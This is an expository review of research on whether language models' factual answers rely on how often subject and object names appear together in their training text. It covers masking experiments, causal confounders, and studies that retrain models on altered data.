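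Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the prompt instead of the training text. They took Wikipedia sentences that state a fact, hid the object and asked BERT and similar models to restore it. They then hid more words and measured how far the right answer fell in the model's ranking, scoring first place as 1, second as 0.5 and so on. For BERT-base, the score fell by 0.409 when they hid the words nearest the gap, by 0.178 when they hid words that often occur with the answer, and by 0.159 when they hid the words that express the subject and relation. Hiding random words changed it by 0.108.

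The models therefore used the fact-bearing words least, although only by a small margin over the co-occurring ones. The two groups can also overlap, since a subject's name may be a word that often occurs with the answer. Models did better on paraphrased prompts for the facts where they depended more on the subject and relation, while dependence on co-occurring words had little or no relation to success. These experiments show which words a model uses, but not which statistics of the training text led it to use them. They also give no evidence that RoBERTa relies less on co-occurring words in general, since its base model lost 0.209 points when Li and colleagues hid those words, more than BERT-base did.

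Models may reach correct answers in different ways. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) sorted the predictions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into fact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text completion. They classed a prediction as guesswork if the model did not repeat it when the prompt was reworded. Their examples of heuristics were confident answers about invented people, whom the models could not have read about. They counted an answer as fact recall only if it was confident and correct, concerned a well-known subject, and had no obvious clue in the subject's name or the prompt's wording.

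Saynova and colleagues then disrupted a model's internal representation of the subject and restored it piece by piece. For fact recall, restoring the middle layers at the last word of the subject brought back much of the original prediction. They found no similar peak in recovery for heuristics. A small classifier could use these measurements to identify the category with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that recall and heuristics differ inside the models, although the researchers acknowledge that their filters miss some heuristics. The filters also do not check how often the subject and object appear together, so "France" for Paris could pass as fact recall even if the model had only learned that the two names go together.

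Co-occurrence can also be useful evidence of truth. For *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) took 700 sentences from models' answers and counted how often each sentence's subject and object appeared near each other in Wikipedia. The sentences were correct 24% of the time when the count was zero and 81% of the time when it was at least 20. The researchers then trained models further with a reward that penalized sentences with low counts and gave a small bonus to those with high counts. They combined this with a reward for correct final answers, and accuracy improved for all six models on all five sets of questions.

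Combining the two rewards was important. For the smallest model, accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 57.84% to 66.19% with both rewards, but only to 59.02% without the reward for correct answers and 59.61% without the counts. Fan and colleagues ignore the relation between two things when they look up the pair, so a false sentence can still earn the bonus if the two often appear together. For example, a sentence that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace could earn it if the two names appear together often enough.

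## Do the causal claims hold when the training data are changed?

The 2022 estimates are causal only if the researchers measured every variable that affects both the word statistic and the model's answer. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption "strong and untestable", because data on the measured variables can't rule out an unmeasured one. A sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole effect, but Elazar and colleagues left this to later work.

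A rough version is possible with figures already given. Suppose that counts have no effect and BERT-large just tends to give right answers. Ignoring the adjustment, its subject-object effect would then be the product of two numbers: how much more likely the model is to give an object because it is right, and how much more often top objects are right than runners-up. BERT-large chose the right object for 48.1% of triples on LAMA's own patterns, so the first number is unlikely to be much above 48 points. An effect of 19.81 points would then require top objects to be right about 41 points more often than runners-up. The 2022 paper does not report that gap. If the gap is smaller, something besides knowledge must contribute to the effect, though not necessarily co-occurrence.

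### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

One possible confounder is how common the object is in the text overall. A common word tends to share more sentences with any given subject, and a model may also be more likely to output common words whatever the prompt. For a little-known village, "France" may be the top object partly because "France" is a common word, and the model may answer "France" for the same reason. Adjusting for the number of shared sentences does not remove this confounding, because two objects in the same bin can have very different overall frequencies. The causal graph has no variable for overall frequency, so applying the backdoor criterion to it could not identify the need to adjust for that frequency.

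Binning the counts also makes the truth of a fact a confounder again. In the graph, adjusting for the exact count would prevent this, but the highest bin groups Paris and France (31,535 shared sentences) with Paris and Germany (3,042). Within that bin, the pair that makes the capital triple true still has the higher count.

Narrower bins would help only up to a point. A subject's top object shares more sentences with it than the runner-up does, so we couldn't compare France with Germany for Paris if we matched on exact counts. The comparison would need another subject whose runner-up shares 31,535 sentences with it, and the two cases would then have different prompts.

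The choice of control is a deeper problem. The Obama example compares the same object, Chicago, under two versions of the training text, but the estimate compares two objects under one version. Apple shares only thirteen more sentences with Safari than Google does, but it also makes the browser, so the extra sentences are probably not the main reason a model would prefer "Apple". Google is therefore a poor substitute for the case where Apple appears slightly less often with Safari.

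### Errors in the counts

The counts contain errors because a search for a name also finds other things with that name and misses mentions of the right thing under a different name. "Safari", for example, can mean a browser or a trip. The counts for Apple and Google differ by only thirteen sentences, so a few false matches could reverse their order, and the study would then treat the wrong company as the top object. Random errors usually bias an estimated effect towards zero, but errors that mostly affect common or ambiguous names could bias it in either direction.

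*LMEnt* links mentions in English Wikipedia to entries in Wikidata. It combines the articles' own links with software that identifies names from context and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. "Buffalo" can then count as a football team in one sentence and a city in another.

They compared this method with string searches for 1,000 people, places and other things, using a language model to judge whether each passage mentioned the right one. The method found more correct passages than the string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of the 1,000, depending on which search it was compared with. Even when they retrieved many passages per name, more than 97% of the method's passages were correct, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search on standard names and 27% for a search that ignored case and included nicknames.

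Counts like these would rank each subject's objects more reliably. They would still treat all correct mentions as equal, although the *LMEnt* data suggest they are not. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of explicit mentions, as opposed to pronouns or descriptions. Better counting also would not remove confounding by the truth of the fact or by the object's overall frequency.

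### Retraining on altered text

Researchers can avoid much of this confounding by controlling which co-occurrences a model is trained on. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for a model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. They grouped trivia questions by their number of relevant documents, sampled 100 from each group and deleted all the documents relevant to the sampled questions. Then they trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text.

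The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them. Both models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the drop. But the deletion removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, so the comparison does not separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of losing so much text.

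They also tested whether the number of documents that mention a question's subject, or its answer, predicts accuracy as well as the number that mention both. Each single-name count correlated with accuracy in general, but neither did among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents. This slightly eases the concern about the answer's overall frequency, but the test measured how often models are right, not which wrong answers they prefer.

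Nadkarni and colleagues, including Elazar, made smaller changes. They used two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are left-to-right models whose training text is public. They took a version of each model saved early in training, edited the next portion of text and retrained the model on it, for 500 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger. The targeted facts came from 12 ParaRel relations. In the original run, the model had first answered them correctly at the end of that portion and still did so at later checks. The researchers replaced matching documents with unrelated ones, so the amount of text stayed about the same. They ran each condition five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

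When they replaced the documents that contained both subject and object (0.5% to 4.7% of the total), accuracy on the targeted facts fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives a relation's most common object. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name (17.3% to 43.7% of the total), the model did not learn the facts at all. Conversely, they moved documents containing both names forward from the next portion of text. This raised accuracy on facts the model had not yet learned, but not to 100%, even though the original model answered all of them correctly one checkpoint later. In all these experiments, accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the edits did not simply make the models better or worse in general.

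Removing co-occurrences from the latest portion of text did not reduce accuracy to the baseline, so they were not the only reason the model learned a fact. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from earlier text, which the researchers did not change. But the model also had that earlier text when they removed every mention, and it still failed to learn. Some of what it needed must therefore have been in documents that named only the subject or only the object. A few of these may have stated the fact, since a document can call Paris "the French capital" without containing the word "France".

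In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in another language. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text, continued its training on Persian text and tested it on 500 facts in Persian. For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four close alternatives, such as other large cities in the same country.

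| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| No sentences with both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| No sentences with the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, but none with a subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The last row is the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Deleting a similar amount of other text did not lower accuracy, so the drop to 32.4% comes from the particular sentences that Oji and colleagues removed. They trained only one model per condition, so small differences in the table could be chance. A model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, so the effective floor is above the 20% expected from random guessing.

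The drop from 40.0% to 32.4% is also relevant to the 2022 study, which counted names only when they appeared in the same sentence. Oji and colleagues suggest that their model had learned facts from documents in which the subject and object appear in different sentences. If so, same-sentence counts miss some of the text from which a model learns a fact.

In another version, the researchers replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that kept the name. Accuracy was 28.0%, lower than when they deleted the sentences. Seeing a name many times did not help the model without informative text around it, although the repetitive replacement sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy.

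### Did the models lose a count or a statement?

These experiments are evidence that text mentioning the subject and object together affects models' factual predictions. They do not show that models use the co-occurrence as a shortcut, because deleting a document that mentions both names may also delete a statement of the fact.

Checks confirm that many documents of the kind deleted state the fact and many do not. Kandpal and colleagues read one matched document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Nadkarni and colleagues likewise found that only a fraction of their matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, though most were broadly relevant.

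Oji and colleagues repeated their evaluation with wrong answers drawn at random from the same relation, which offers a partial test. A model can often reject these by broad association, for instance by choosing an Iranian city for someone with a Persian name. Deleting the sentences with both names lowered the score by 7.4 points with random alternatives and 6.6 points with close ones. If those sentences had taught only broad associations, the drop should have occurred mainly with random alternatives. The model had therefore lost information about particular pairs, but this could have been either a fact or a strong association between two names.

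A cleaner experiment would change the count but not the stated facts, for instance by adding sentences that mention Obama and Washington without saying where he was born. None of these three studies did this for factual predictions.

Nadkarni and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the count in a separate experiment on gender bias. They gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. The models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession. The researchers then swapped the gender of stereotypical pronouns in documents that mentioned these professions, left the rest of the text unchanged and retrained the models. The gap in accuracy shrank for both model sizes. This is good evidence that changing which words appear together can change a model's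 answers. It still does not isolate the count completely, because some of the swapped pronouns presumably referred to people in those professions, so the edits also changed the information about who does the work.

The retraining studies also differ from the 2022 study in ways that limit any direct comparison:

| Study | Models | Training on altered text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | masked language models, fully trained | none | whether the model gives the top object or the runner-up, right or wrong |
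| Kandpal and colleagues | left-to-right, 4.8 billion parameters | all of training | correct answers to trivia questions |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | left-to-right, 1 and 7 billion | 150 or 500 steps early in training | correct choice among a relation's objects |
| Oji and colleagues | left-to-right, 572 million | continued training in a second language | correct choice among five answers |

The most important difference is that the 2022 study measured a preference for one object over another, while the later studies measured accuracy. A fall in accuracy doesn't show what the model answered instead, so a model that switched to the object that appears next most often with the subject would look the same as one that guessed at random. None of the later studies retrained a BERT-family model, so they also can't confirm or correct the size of the 2022 effects.

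### The frequency of names and topics

Chan and colleagues, including Elazar, changed how often individual names appear in the training text. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but the training text mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the more frequent name will answer "France".

The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of practice comparisons. In ordinary text, a few countries receive most of the mentions. For some models, they selected passages so that each country appeared about equally often. They then measured how well frequency predicted the models' choices at each stage of training.

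With ordinary text, frequency was the best predictor early on. Evening out the mentions made this phase much weaker, and evening out the practice comparisons as well made it nearly disappear. The models trained with both changes also learned to compare correctly the soonest. The experiment is direct evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early heuristic. My one reservation is that Chan and colleagues had to choose different passages to even out the mentions, perhaps with less about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar, so the subject matter changed too.

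The researchers found similar phases in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the earliest saved version of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 variants of the comparison tasks. Partial knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the 15 include eight of the nine variants that ask for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer. But the researchers did not alter the training text of these larger models, and they acknowledge having no causal evidence at that scale.

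This work studies how often single names appear, not how often two names appear together, so it does not test the subject-object hypothesis. It does make an object's overall frequency a more credible confounder in the 2022 study. It is unclear how much that frequency would matter there, because the heuristic was strongest at the very start of training and the BERT models were fully trained.

For recent large models, the evidence is mostly observational. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They could not count words in the models' training text, so they used the number of scholarly works on each topic instead. Reference quality rose with the number of works in 37 of the 38 models, with a median correlation of 0.55. Among 16 models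 with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, size explained 42.1% of the variation in quality and the number of works explained another 17.8%.

Even the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They describe their study as correlational and say that a causal test would require controlled training runs. Their measure also mixes how often a topic appears in a model's training data with how many right answers exist. Giving ten correct references is much harder when only 32 works would count, however well the model has learned them.
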